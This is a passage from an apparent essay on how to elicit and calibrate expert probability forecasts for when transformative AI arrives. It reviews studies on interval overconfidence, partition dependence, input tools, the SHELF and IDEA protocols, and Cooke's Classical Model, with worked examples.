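Eyting and Schmidt tested this with 282 people in a Frankfurt laboratory. Some participants made the three predictions, and others divided 100% among four bins that split the possible range equally. The five tasks included the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and the temperature in Frankfurt on a past day. Participants answered each task, received either a weak or a strong hint, and answered again, which gave fifteen cases to compare.

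The curves from the bins were too narrow in eight of the fifteen cases, and those from the predictions in none. But the predictions for the dots and the temperatures were off-center, while the answers in bins were not. The limits of the bins may have served as anchors, giving people who knew little an idea of plausible values. Once people had received a strong hint, the anchors became less useful, and the predictions were at least as accurate as the bins in every task but the dots.

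Eyting and Schmidt recommend asking for predictions when it is hard to find bins that suit everyone. This is the case for TAI forecasts, because bins that are useful to someone with a median of 2029 are nearly useless to someone with a median of 2080. Their payment scheme requires a limited range of outcomes, so it couldn't reward a forecaster who thinks TAI may never come. An analyst could still use the scheme's wording, for example by asking which year a government should plan for if each year of being unprepared is three times as bad as each year of preparing too early. A forecaster who accepts that ratio will name their 25% quantile.

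### Why stated ranges are too narrow

A forecaster's 5% and 95% dates form a 90% range. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and University of California San Diego students about both the industry and the university, so that each group knew one subject better. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the true values but were also narrower. These effects canceled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices. If AI researchers are similar, their knowledge may improve their medians without making their ranges more reliable.

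Part of the overconfidence comes from asking for both ends of a range at once. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts that Soll and Klayman asked some people for a single 80% range and others for two separate bounds, each held with 90% confidence. The two requests are mathematically the same, but people who gave a single range were more overconfident. In one such comparison, cited in an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, single 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and ranges made from two separate bounds contained it 57% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the single ranges would have to be about 2.5 times as wide to contain the truth 80% of the time, and the ranges from separate bounds about 1.6 times as wide.

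Soll and Klayman suggested that people who have to produce two numbers search their memory twice and so find more evidence. This is a reason to ask forecasters for the 10% and 90% dates for TAI separately, with some time to think about each.

People are better at judging a range than producing one. In two experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin asked people for the probability that a given range contained an unknown quantity. This almost eliminated the overconfidence that appeared when people produced such ranges themselves. Teigen and Jørgensen found something similar when they asked people about their own ranges. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes how participants gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain, then estimated that those ranges would contain the true value much less often, for instance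 50% of the time.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Imagine that a person remembers four comparable cases, drawn at random, and gives a range just wide enough to hold them all. On average, the range between the lowest and highest of n random draws contains the next draw with probability

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

which is 60% for four cases. The person would need nineteen cases to reach 90%. But if someone else proposes a range, the share of remembered cases that fall inside it is correct on average, however few there are. A small memory makes that answer noisy without making it overconfident.

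People answering a fixed-year question also judge something they didn't produce, so these results favor it over asking for a 90% range. An analyst who already has a range can ask how likely it is to contain the arrival date and use that probability in the fit, as in the four-step questions used in some expert interviews. If a forecaster gives 2030 to 2050 as her 90% range and then says she is 60% sure of it, the curve should put 60% between those dates. She also needs to say how the other 40% divides between earlier, later and never.

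### What happens when people fill every bin

Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge developed another remedy. They divided the whole range of possible answers into bins, asked for a probability for each, and calculated a 90% range from those probabilities. In one of their experiments, each participant used three formats: bins, a 90% range, and separate estimates of the 5% and 95% quantiles. The ranges calculated from the bins contained the truth significantly more often than those from either other format.

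The bins may have widened people's ranges without making them any less sure of their beliefs. Hu and Simmons (2022) point out in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that people may feel obliged to put something in every bin. A football fan who thinks a team can't possibly score fewer than seven points may still move the slider for that bin a little because it is there.

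Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered studies in which everyone answered the same questions about their confidence. In one, 583 fans of American football predicted how many points a team would score. Some divided 100% among eight bins, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. All of them then estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the result. The average estimate was 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the predictions were that close. Fans who had filled in the bins gave estimates about four percentage points higher than those who had done neither task.

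In another study, 1,816 people guessed what share of the participants would choose one option over another, such as Thanksgiving over Christmas. Filling in bins again raised their confidence by more than four percentage points, whether they did it before or after guessing, but did not make their guesses more accurate. A study with 1,213 people found no effect. Across the ten studies, filling in bins usually increased confidence, apparently by reinforcing what people already thought, though it sometimes made no difference.

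In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could compare them, the ranges calculated from bins were still wider than the ranges people gave directly. Haran's finding therefore holds up, but it doesn't show that people became less confident. For arrival dates, the risk is that bins inflate the late tail. If a form has a bin for every decade to 2150, people are tempted to put a percent or two in each, which could add up to 10% that no one had in mind. The extra probability might improve calibration, since people's ranges start out too narrow, but it would still be a poor guide to what the forecaster thinks about the 2120s.

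Even with every bin filled, the curves tend to be too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, looked for the reason in an experiment with 594 people. They asked, for instance, how long a randomly chosen worker in a particular American city spends commuting. The answer is uncertain because commutes vary, and also because most people don't know how they vary in that city. A well-calibrated forecast has to allow for both. If the uncertainties are independent, their variances add:

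total variance = variance of the outcome around its center + variance of the estimate of the center

Suppose a forecaster's estimate for the arrival of TAI has a standard deviation of 6 years around a central date, and her estimate of that central date has a standard deviation of 8 years. If the two errors are independent, their variances add (36 + 64 = 100), so her forecast should have a standard deviation of 10 years. If she reports only the 6 years and the distributions are normal, her 90% range will contain the arrival date about 68% of the time.

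The experiment's participants made much the same mistake. Soll and colleagues measured concentration from 0 (equal probability in every bin) to 1 (all the probability in one bin). The participants' distributions averaged 0.435, close to the real distributions' 0.404. But people who don't know a distribution exactly should give a wider one. Given how well the participants ranked the bins, they needed a concentration of about 0.24 to be calibrated.

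Around half the participants learned the true median before answering. That made their curves better centered, so more concentrated curves would have been justified. Yet their curves were about as concentrated as those of people who didn't know the median (0.433 versus 0.437 on average). Soll and colleagues conclude from their three experiments that people are aware of their ignorance but don't know how to include it in a distribution.

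A forecaster has no census table for the arrival of transformative AI, so uncertainty about the center of the distribution probably makes up more of her total uncertainty than it did for commuting times. An analyst can ask her how far her median might move if she learned which of the main arguments about AI progress were right. Her answer gives a rough value for the second variance in the formula.

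### How the bins pull the answers

Giving people bins also means choosing where the bins begin and end. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a bias they called partition dependence. People start from equal probabilities for all the options they see and adjust too little, so splitting an option in two raises the total probability they give it. Prava, Clemen and colleagues later modeled the effect for continuous quantities to correct for it.

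A simple version of such a model gives weight w to equal shares. If a forecaster believes pᵢ for bin i and there are n bins, she reports

qᵢ = (1 − w)pᵢ + w/n

The table applies this to the invented forecaster, with a weight of one quarter chosen only for illustration.

| | Before 2032 | 2032–2042 | 2042–2062 | After 2062 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
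| Reported with these four bins | 14% | 29% | 21% | 36% |
| Reported with a separate bin for each year before 2032 | 23% | 26% | 18% | 33% |

With yearly bins before 2032, she reports more than twice the near-term probability she believes. An analyst who offers many narrow bins to get detail about the next few years could get a forecast of early arrival as a side effect.

The bins can also add a dip that the forecaster doesn't believe in. Suppose she believes the probability is 1% a year from 2042 to 2062, but the form has one bin for 2042–2052 and two five-year bins for 2052–2062. With six bins in all and the same weight, she reports about 1.2% a year for 2042–2052 and 1.6% a year for 2052–2062. She also reports about 2.7% a year for the decade before 2042, so her forecast dips between 2042 and 2052.

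Bins of equal width avoid this problem. The pull then shrinks every difference between two bins by the same factor, 1 − w, so it flattens the curve without changing which years are more likely. The final bin covers everything after the last date and has no fixed width, so it still needs separate treatment. A two-part question like the Forecasting Research Institute's would handle it.

A single fixed-year question has two options, arrival by that year or no arrival by then, so the same bias would pull the answer towards 50%. With a weight of one quarter on 50%, the invented forecaster's 10% by 2032 would become 20%, making early arrival look more likely. But AI researchers' answers to fixed-year questions make early arrival look less likely than their answers to the other form of question do, so partition dependence can't cause that difference.

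Equal shares can score better than people's own forecasts. The NRC review describes a study in which Staël von Holstein asked 72 people, including bankers, statisticians and students, to forecast share prices two weeks ahead. He had chosen five ranges of price change that were about equally likely. Of the 72 participants, 69 would have scored better by putting 20% on each range every time, because the ranges already reflected most of what anyone could know about the prices. An analyst can use past data to choose such ranges for share prices, but there is no comparable record for TAI.

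In a large panel, the organizers can easily test for this bias by giving randomly chosen halves of the panel different bins and comparing the totals for the same period. If the half with yearly bins gives 2027–2032 much more probability than the other half, the bins have affected the forecast. In a small panel, asking for quantiles avoids this bias but brings back the narrow ranges and the confusion about order.

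### Sliders, text boxes and drawn curves

The tool for entering a distribution can also affect the result. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) knew the correct distribution because they controlled the information each participant saw. Some participants built the whole distribution in a simple graphical tool, while others answered direct questions about averages, quantiles and ranges. Statistics calculated from the graphical answers were more accurate than the direct answers, both for individuals and for the group. In a tool of this kind, people place small equal units of probability in bins, so they can think in counts instead of percentages.

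Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, did not test that tool but compared four others. They recruited 372 participants on Amazon's online labor platform, Mechanical Turk, and each participant used one tool. The first let people draw a distribution by clicking to create points and dragging them, with straight lines joining the points. The second used sliders and the third used text boxes, both with a separate entry for each bin. The fourth, which imitated Metaculus's tool, showed a bell curve with three handles that set its center, spread and skew.

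Participants saw a target shape and had 45 or 15 seconds to copy it. Over 24 screens they copied four shapes: a symmetric peak, a skewed peak, two peaks, and two uneven peaks with random noise. Each shape appeared with 7, 15 and 30 bins. The accuracy score was 100 minus the sum of the absolute differences across all bins, in percentage points, so a score of 60 means about 20% of the probability was in the wrong bins. A perfect copy earned 20 cents.

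| | Drawing | Sliders | Text boxes | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screens | 60.6 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| 7 bins | 68.5 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 48.3 |
| 30 bins | 51.8 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 47.5 |
| Two peaks | 54.1 | 50.4 | 43.5 | 37.4 |
| Two peaks, 7 bins, 45 seconds | 69.1 | 82.7 | 73.0 | 40.1 |
| Screens with little or no effort, out of 24 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 11.4 |

Drawing was the most accurate method overall, and it lost much less accuracy than sliders or text boxes as the number of bins grew. With only seven bins, sliders did about as well as drawing, and they were clearly better for a shape with two peaks when people also had 45 seconds. A forecaster who expects a dip between two peaks and has a few minutes might therefore do well with a small number of sliders. The bell curve can't show two peaks, so it would remove a real dip from the forecast without any warning.

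The low scores for the bell curve also reflect a lack of effort. The tool started from a wide bell shape that already earned some money, and nearly everyone left more than three screens almost untouched. The two people who didn't averaged 67, no worse than drawing, but two people are too few for a comparison. Crosetto and de Haan also found that the bell curve frustrated participants significantly more than drawing did. Paid experts might be more patient than people earning a few cents per screen.

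Participants then used the same tools to forecast the highest temperature in New York City on July 4, 2022, about two weeks away, and on the same day in 2042. The form had 31 bins of two degrees Fahrenheit each. Drawing produced smoother combined forecasts with fewer isolated spikes. About 8.5% of people using sliders and 6.7% of those using text boxes put all their probability into a single bin, but no one using drawing or the bell curve did. Those who did probably wanted to avoid filling in all the bins, since it is unlikely that so many people were certain of the temperature to within two degrees.

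When the 2022 forecasts were scored against the day's actual high of 85°F, those made with the drawing tool did best on two proper scoring rules. The average forecast was closer with sliders (85.0°F) than with drawing (87.6°F), but many slider users had put a lot of probability on the wrong temperatures, and their errors canceled out in the average.

For 2042, the 95% interval that Crosetto and de Haan calculated was about 23 degrees wide with drawing, 46 with the bell curve, 56 with sliders and 72 with text boxes. People were randomly assigned a tool, so there was no reason to expect their beliefs to differ this much. With drawing and with sliders, the interval for 2042 was no wider than the one for 2022. Daily weather accounts for much of the uncertainty in both years, but twenty years of climate change should add some. Soll and colleagues similarly found that people don't widen their forecasts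 when they know less.

The smoothness of the drawn forecasts isn't evidence that they are closer to what people believe, because the tool joins the points with straight lines. A person who clicks five times gets a curve over all 31 bins, most of which the software has filled in. This is also interpolation, except that the forecaster sees the result and can change it. A copying task measures only how well people can reproduce a correct answer shown on the screen. A forecaster can draw a neat curve through the 2050s in a few seconds without having a settled view about them.

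## Interview protocols that show experts the fitted curve

A forecaster who draws her own curve can see what the software has filled in. In an interview, a facilitator instead asks the forecaster for a few judgments, fits a curve to them, and tells her what the curve implies about questions she hasn't answered. She can then accept the curve or change it. Most experience with such interviews comes from medicine, food safety and ecology.

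### The Sheffield framework

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of templates, slides and software for interviewing experts. They designed it for groups, but according to the SHELF website it needs only trivial changes for a single expert.

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop he ran for the UK Department of Health in July 2014. Five experts judged how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Like a TAI forecast, this was a judgment about the distant future that nobody could check at the time.

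Before such a workshop, the organizers put the relevant evidence into a dossier, and the experts add what is missing. Without the dossier, the experts would rely too much on whatever they remembered most easily, such as their own recent work. They also agree on an exact definition of the quantity they will estimate. The 2014 group spent the whole morning on preparation, including a practice round, and began the first real question at 14:15.

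Each expert then privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. To test these limits, the facilitator asks her to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside them. Unless her first reaction is that the report must be wrong, she should widen the limits. The limits have no exact probability attached, because O'Hagan doubts that people can tell "95% sure" from "almost sure". He once asked people on his courses for an upper limit on the length of a taxi ride. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked them to be "95% sure" or "almost sure", though the sample was small.

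Next, the expert finds her median and quartiles by bisection. The limits come first partly to make her consider extreme values, and partly because people adjust too little from any number they already have in mind. Because the limits lie on opposite sides of the median, their effects on her estimate should roughly cancel.

The facilitator can instead ask for tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts, or have the expert place chips in about ten bins. Experts find the chips easy to use, but O'Hagan warns that they are tempted to arrange the chips into a nice shape. An expert who does this with arrival dates might smooth away a dip in probability that she believes is real. Bins also distort the answers, as the experiments on partition dependence showed, so the SHELF guidance favors quartiles or tertiles.

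In *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, Alhussain and Oakley (2017) asked for the 5% and 95% quantiles because, in their experience, experts find moderate quantiles harder to judge. They chose the extreme quantiles knowing that people's judgements of them tend to be less well calibrated.

Quartiles have a practical advantage for fitting. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that for many distributions the SHELF software needs at least one probability below 40% and one above 60%. Quartiles provide both, at 25% and 75%. The invented forecaster from earlier, who gave 10%, 40% and 60%, would just miss the requirement because her highest probability is exactly 60%. Setting aside her 20% chance of "never", as before, raises that probability to 75%, which is high enough.

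### Feedback and revision

Once the software has fitted a curve, the facilitator reads out some of its features, typically the 5% and 95% quantiles. If the expert gave only quartiles, she never stated these numbers herself. She either accepts them or changes her answers, in which case the facilitator fits the curve again.

Feedback can also express an expert's certainty as an equivalent number of observations. Oakley and colleagues describe an expert who expects about 5% of patients to still be alive at some later date, and is 99% sure that the figure lies between 3% and 7%. A curve fitted to those answers represents as much information as observing 948 patients. If she has treated far fewer, she may be overconfident. They advise caution with this comparison because not everything an expert knows is equivalent to a count of patients.

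In the 2014 workshop, the experts rejected the first fitted curve because it was symmetric and their judgments weren't. The second curve was a lognormal that began at −2%, and O'Hagan pointed out that it ruled out any larger fall in the rate of illness. This limit came from the formula, and the experts knew it was too strict, but they accepted it because they thought a larger fall was unlikely enough to ignore.

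With several experts, all this happens after a group discussion in which the facilitator reveals their private judgments and they explain their differences. They then agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing them. This observer wouldn't side completely with any one expert, so nobody has to give up their own view. O'Hagan reports that his groups have always agreed on such a distribution.

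For the group's judgments, he advises changing the form of the question. If the experts have each given a median, asking them for the observer's median encourages them to haggle over a compromise. The facilitator can instead ask for the probability that the quantity exceeds each of three chosen values.

The 2014 group put the chance of an increase of more than 4% at 20%, although four of the five experts had individually put it at 25% or higher. O'Hagan says he questioned this and the experts had reasons, but the written record doesn't include those reasons. He concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the group's figure is defensible.

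### IDEA and the four-step question

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, see one another's answers, discuss them and answer privately again. An analyst then averages the second set of answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a coral reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but the other expert's guess raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

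For quantities, the facilitator usually asks the expert for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the first two. People are better at judging how likely a range they chose is to contain the truth than at producing a range for a set probability. Hemming and colleagues usually restrict the confidence to between 50% and 100%, because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside her range than inside it.

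Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step question in three studies, reported in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. Two groups of health experts (21 and 24 people) predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Earlier research had found much larger shortfalls.

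The second and third studies also compared the four-step question with a three-step version that sets the confidence level in advance. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit is probably real but could be very small.

Since everyone chooses a different confidence level, the analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. For a best guess B, limits L and U, stated confidence C and target confidence S, the new limits are

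B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose that at the start of 2027 an expert gives 2029 as the earliest plausible date for TAI, 2055 as the latest and 2036 as her best guess, with 65% confidence. Stretching her range to 80% confidence gives 2027 to 2059, and stretching it to 90% gives 2026 to 2062, which begins before the interview. Hemming and colleagues cut off impossible values. For arrival dates, stretching the logarithm of the waiting time would be better, and gives 2028 to 2070 at 90%.

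The formula also assumes that a range grows in proportion to the probability it contains. For a bell curve, a 90% range is 1.76 times as wide as a 65% range, but the formula makes it only 1.38 times as wide. Hemming and colleagues use the rescaled ranges mainly to start the discussion, and experts can correct them in the second round.

The standard protocol wasn't designed to produce a whole distribution, and it doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues) treats it as the median and splits the probability outside the range equally between the two sides. An expert who thinks TAI may never arrive would need to put more of that probability on the late side, so the facilitator has to ask her how to divide it.

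They also found that averaging the experts' limits worked less well than averaging their probabilities. Eight groups, with 58 experts in all, answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. In the median group, the 90% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time when the analysts averaged limits and 85% of the time when they averaged probabilities. Averaging limits can discard disagreement altogether. If one expert expects TAI between 2028 and 2032 and another expects it between 2050 and 2060, the average range is 2039 to 2046, a period in which neither expects it.

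### Survival curves and conditional questions

Health economics has the closest established practice to forecasting an arrival date. A drug trial may follow patients for only a few months or years, but estimating the drug's value requires projecting their survival over a lifetime. Survival curves that look almost identical during the trial can diverge widely afterwards. Oakley and colleagues wrote their guidance for appraisals by NICE, which assesses whether new treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England.

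A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive at each time, and its counterpart here is 1 − F(t), the probability that TAI hasn't arrived by time t. Doctors have data for the early part of their curve and are estimating a fact about many patients, whereas TAI arrives once or never, so its curve describes only the forecaster's uncertainty.

Oakley and colleagues recommend asking doctors for at least a probability distribution for the share of patients alive at some date after the trial ends and a description of how the hazard (here, the death rate among those still alive) might change. If the doctors also judge survival at several dates, the analyst has to fit all the answers into one curve that never rises.

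The training covers how the two kinds of judgment are related, which is easy to get wrong. If survival falls by the same amount each year, the density is constant but the hazard rises.

Conditional questions test whether an expert's survival figures match what she believes about the hazard. Suppose a doctor expects 40% of patients to be alive after five years and 20% after ten. The facilitator asks what share of those alive at year 5 will still be alive at year 10. The answers have to satisfy

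S(10) = S(5) × S(10 given 5)

so she should say 50%. If she says 70%, her ten-year figure should be 28%, not 20%. The hazard in the first five years averages 18% a year. Her original answers lower it to 14% a year in the next five, while her conditional answer lowers it to 7%. She has to decide how much safer patients are once they have survived for five years.

Another check, which Oakley and colleagues call scenario testing, compares an expert's answers with what a constant hazard would produce. A hazard that stayed at 18% would leave 16% of the patients alive after ten years. Either of the doctor's figures therefore implies that the hazard falls, and she should be able to explain why.

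Alhussain and Oakley avoid asking experts to update on hypothetical data, since an expert may not find the data credible or may not react to it as she would to real data. Conditional questions carry a similar risk, because an expert asked to imagine 2040 without TAI may picture a war or a ban and answer only for that world. The facilitator should ask what she is imagining before using her number.

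### How an interview could catch a dip

In a hypothetical interview at the start of 2027, a facilitator and an AI researcher agree on a definition of TAI, and the researcher gives a 20% chance that it never arrives. If it does arrive, she puts the plausible limits at 2028 and 2100, the median at 2040 and the quartiles at 2032 and 2046. Multiplying the probabilities for her quartiles and median by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2032, 40% by 2040 and 60% by 2046.

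The facilitator fits a lognormal distribution to the arrival dates. The curve looks reasonable, with a single peak around 2030. But it gives a 45% probability of arrival by 2040, and the expert said 40%, so he also works out what her own answers imply for each period.

| Period | Probability added | Average yearly probability | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2032 | 20 points | 4.0% | 4.5% |
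| 2032–2040 | 20 points | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 2040–2046 | 20 points | 3.3% | 6.8% |

The expert's answers contain a dip in the 2030s that the fitted lognormal smoothed over. If the interviewer had shown her only the fitted curve, she might have approved it without either of them noticing the dip.

Before mentioning the dip, the interviewer asks the expert how likely TAI is to arrive by 2040 if it hasn't arrived by 2032. She says 30%. Her earlier answers, 20% by 2032 and 40% by 2040, imply (40 − 20) / 80, or 25%. He shows her the table and asks whether she expects a slow period in the 2030s.

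Suppose she doesn't. She trusts the 30% more than her median, which she chose partly because 2040 was a round number. Her probability of TAI by 2040 becomes 20% + 0.3 × 80%, or 44%. The yearly averages are now 4%, 3% and 2.7%, and the dip is gone. Her median, assuming TAI arrives, moves from 2040 to late 2038.

She could also have removed the dip by giving transformative AI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2032. That would make the near future look considerably safer, so the facilitator shouldn't make the choice for her.

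Now suppose she does expect a slow period. She thinks current methods will either succeed while spending on chips is still growing fast, or fail. If they fail, she expects TAI to need new ideas that will take well over a decade. The facilitator can then use SHELF's extension method, in which the expert first judges whether current methods are enough and then gives dates for each case. The final curve can have more than one peak.

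She gives a 25% chance that current methods are enough. If they are, she expects TAI by 2032 with 80% probability and by 2040 with certainty. If they aren't, she gives it no chance before 2032, 20% by 2040 and 45% by 2046. Combining the cases gives 20%, 40% and 59% for the three dates, nearly the same as her original answers. The dip stays in the curve, and the record now includes her reason for it, which other people can dispute.

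The story about two routes would not have been enough on its own to support a dip. If she had given 35% by 2040 for the second case, the combined figure for that year would have been 51%, with no dip.

### SHELF against the Classical Model

The Classical Model combines experts' judgments without discussion, giving more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) compared it with SHELF in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions alone and later again as a group. To score the Classical Model on each question, the analysts calculated the weights from the other nine.

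| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores that use the whole distribution, while the Classical Model had more accurate medians. With three experts and ten questions, this is weak evidence for either. The SHELF group also considered every question a second time, with a facilitator who could explain it. On four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people, one expert's answers had been far from the others', and the discussion brought the experts' answers closer together. Some of SHELF's advantage may therefore come from clearing up misunderstandings, which IDEA's discussion could also do.

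The specialists also judged five unknown quantities for a clinical trial. For three, averaging their curves with equal weights produced a curve with two peaks. In one of these, a new test was likely to detect about 80% or nearly 100% of certain cases, but unlikely to detect about 90%. Williams and colleagues could think of no plausible reason for this dip, and after discussion the specialists agreed on a curve with one peak.

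An average of TAI forecasts can have a dip when some people expect TAI around 2030 and others around 2045, even if no individual forecast has one. But if the experts still disagree after talking, and a funder can't tell who is right, two peaks may describe the funder's uncertainty better than a single compromise peak around 2037.

### Cost, anchoring and group pressure

These interviews take a lot of time. O'Hagan's workshop produced three distributions in a day. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an IDEA exercise, then two to six weeks to run it. O'Hagan replies that people can reserve the full procedure for the judgments that matter most to a decision, and that a scientist can act as both facilitator and expert. Someone publishing a personal TAI forecast could do the arithmetic in the table above in a few minutes.

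A more serious worry is that experts will anchor on the fitted curve. Oakley and colleagues warn that a doctor who first sees a model's survival curve may not move far enough away from it. O'Hagan demonstrated anchoring by asking about 180 people for the probabilities that England and Wales had more than 2 million and more than 8 million Muslims. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both.

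The main way to keep a fitted curve from influencing an expert's judgments is to collect them before showing her any curve. This doesn't protect her revisions, which she makes while looking at the curve. The facilitator can reduce its influence on them by asking conditional questions before revealing the implied answers, as in the invented interview, and by showing two curves that fit equally well but have different tails. He should also avoid suggesting that a dip is a mistake, because she may remove it to please him.

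The protocols differ on when to present background evidence. In SHELF, experts read the dossier first, so that they don't rely on memory. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background information until after the first round, so that experts don't anchor on it. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which protocol is most accurate overall, because no one has randomly assigned enough real experts to different protocols on questions in their own field.

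According to Wilson and colleagues, group discussion also risks domination by a few vocal experts, deference to senior people and groupthink. SHELF addresses these risks by collecting private judgments first, and O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another participant. The facilitator also compares the group's curve with the private ones, and challenges it if it is much narrower and nothing in the discussion explains why.

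Wilson and colleagues prefer a probabilistic version of the Delphi method, in which experts exchange anonymous answers and reasons over several rounds without meeting. This removes most of the social pressure, but also the chance to notice that someone is confused. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried it, the organizers emailed the experts detailed instructions. O'Hagan reports that the answers showed the experts had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

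## Calibration records from structured expert judgment

An interview can make a forecaster's curve agree with her other judgments, but checking whether her stated uncertainty is realistic requires comparing her forecasts with outcomes. One of the largest collections of such comparisons comes from the Classical Model, a method Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanoes, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

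### How the Classical Model scores experts

Along with the study's main questions, each expert answers seed questions, which test her calibration. She gives 5%, 50% and 95% points for each (and in some studies quartiles as well). These three points divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is calibrated, the true answers should fall in the intervals in roughly those proportions.

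*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formulas. With N seed questions, let pₖ be the probability of interval k and sₖ the share of true answers that fell in it. The test statistic is

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty interval adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The accuracy score is the chance that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, which the analyst takes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert fails the usual test if her score is below 0.05.

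An expert can be accurate and still say very little, so there is also an information score that rewards narrowness. For each question, the analyst finds the range that covers all the experts' answers and the truth, and extends it by 10% at both ends. The score is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

averaged over the questions, where rₖ is the share of the range that interval k takes up. Multiplying accuracy by information gives the expert's weight. The analyst usually gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below some cut-off, and then combines the rest in a linear pool.

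Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every range runs from 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same three points for every question.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% points | 20, 45, 75 | 30, 45, 65 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| T | 0.9 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
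| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Information | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.016 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 52% | 45% | 3% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 54% | 46% | 0% |

Expert C is almost four times as informative as expert A but gets hardly any weight, because five of the ten correct answers fell outside her 90% ranges. Accuracy can vary by a factor of thousands, while information rarely varies by more than a factor of ten, so their product depends mostly on accuracy. Expert B gets nearly as much weight as A because B's ranges are narrower and only somewhat less accurate.

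A single question can also change the accuracy score a lot. A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.31, though they differ by only one true answer, which fell inside A's 90% range and outside B's. The test is also lenient with so few questions. An expert who misses four answers out of ten, two above the range and two below, scores 0.10 and passes, although her 90% ranges contained the true answer only 60% of the time.

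### The record since 2006

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collects 49 studies completed since 2006, in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of seed questions from their own fields. Of these experts, 133 (26%) passed the accuracy test at the 5% level. About 95% should have passed if all of them had been calibrated and the seed questions had been independent. Still, most studies had one or two experts who passed, and the best expert's accuracy score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

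That spread could be luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues built 1,000 artificial panels for each study, in which every "expert" was a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some people do seem to be consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least across one set of questions on one subject.

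A separate question is whether giving better experts more weight improves a forecast. The direct test would be to wait for the answers to the questions of interest, but Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that these rarely become known. Researchers therefore split the seed questions. With ten seed questions, the analyst calculates weights from eight, scores the combined forecast on the other two, and averages the scores over all 45 ways to choose the eight.

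Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of accuracy and information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, the chance of performance weights winning at least 42 would be about 1 in 5.5 million. The studies aren't fully independent, since six concern grants for children's health insurance and four concern antimicrobial resistance in different European countries, but that can hardly explain the whole result.

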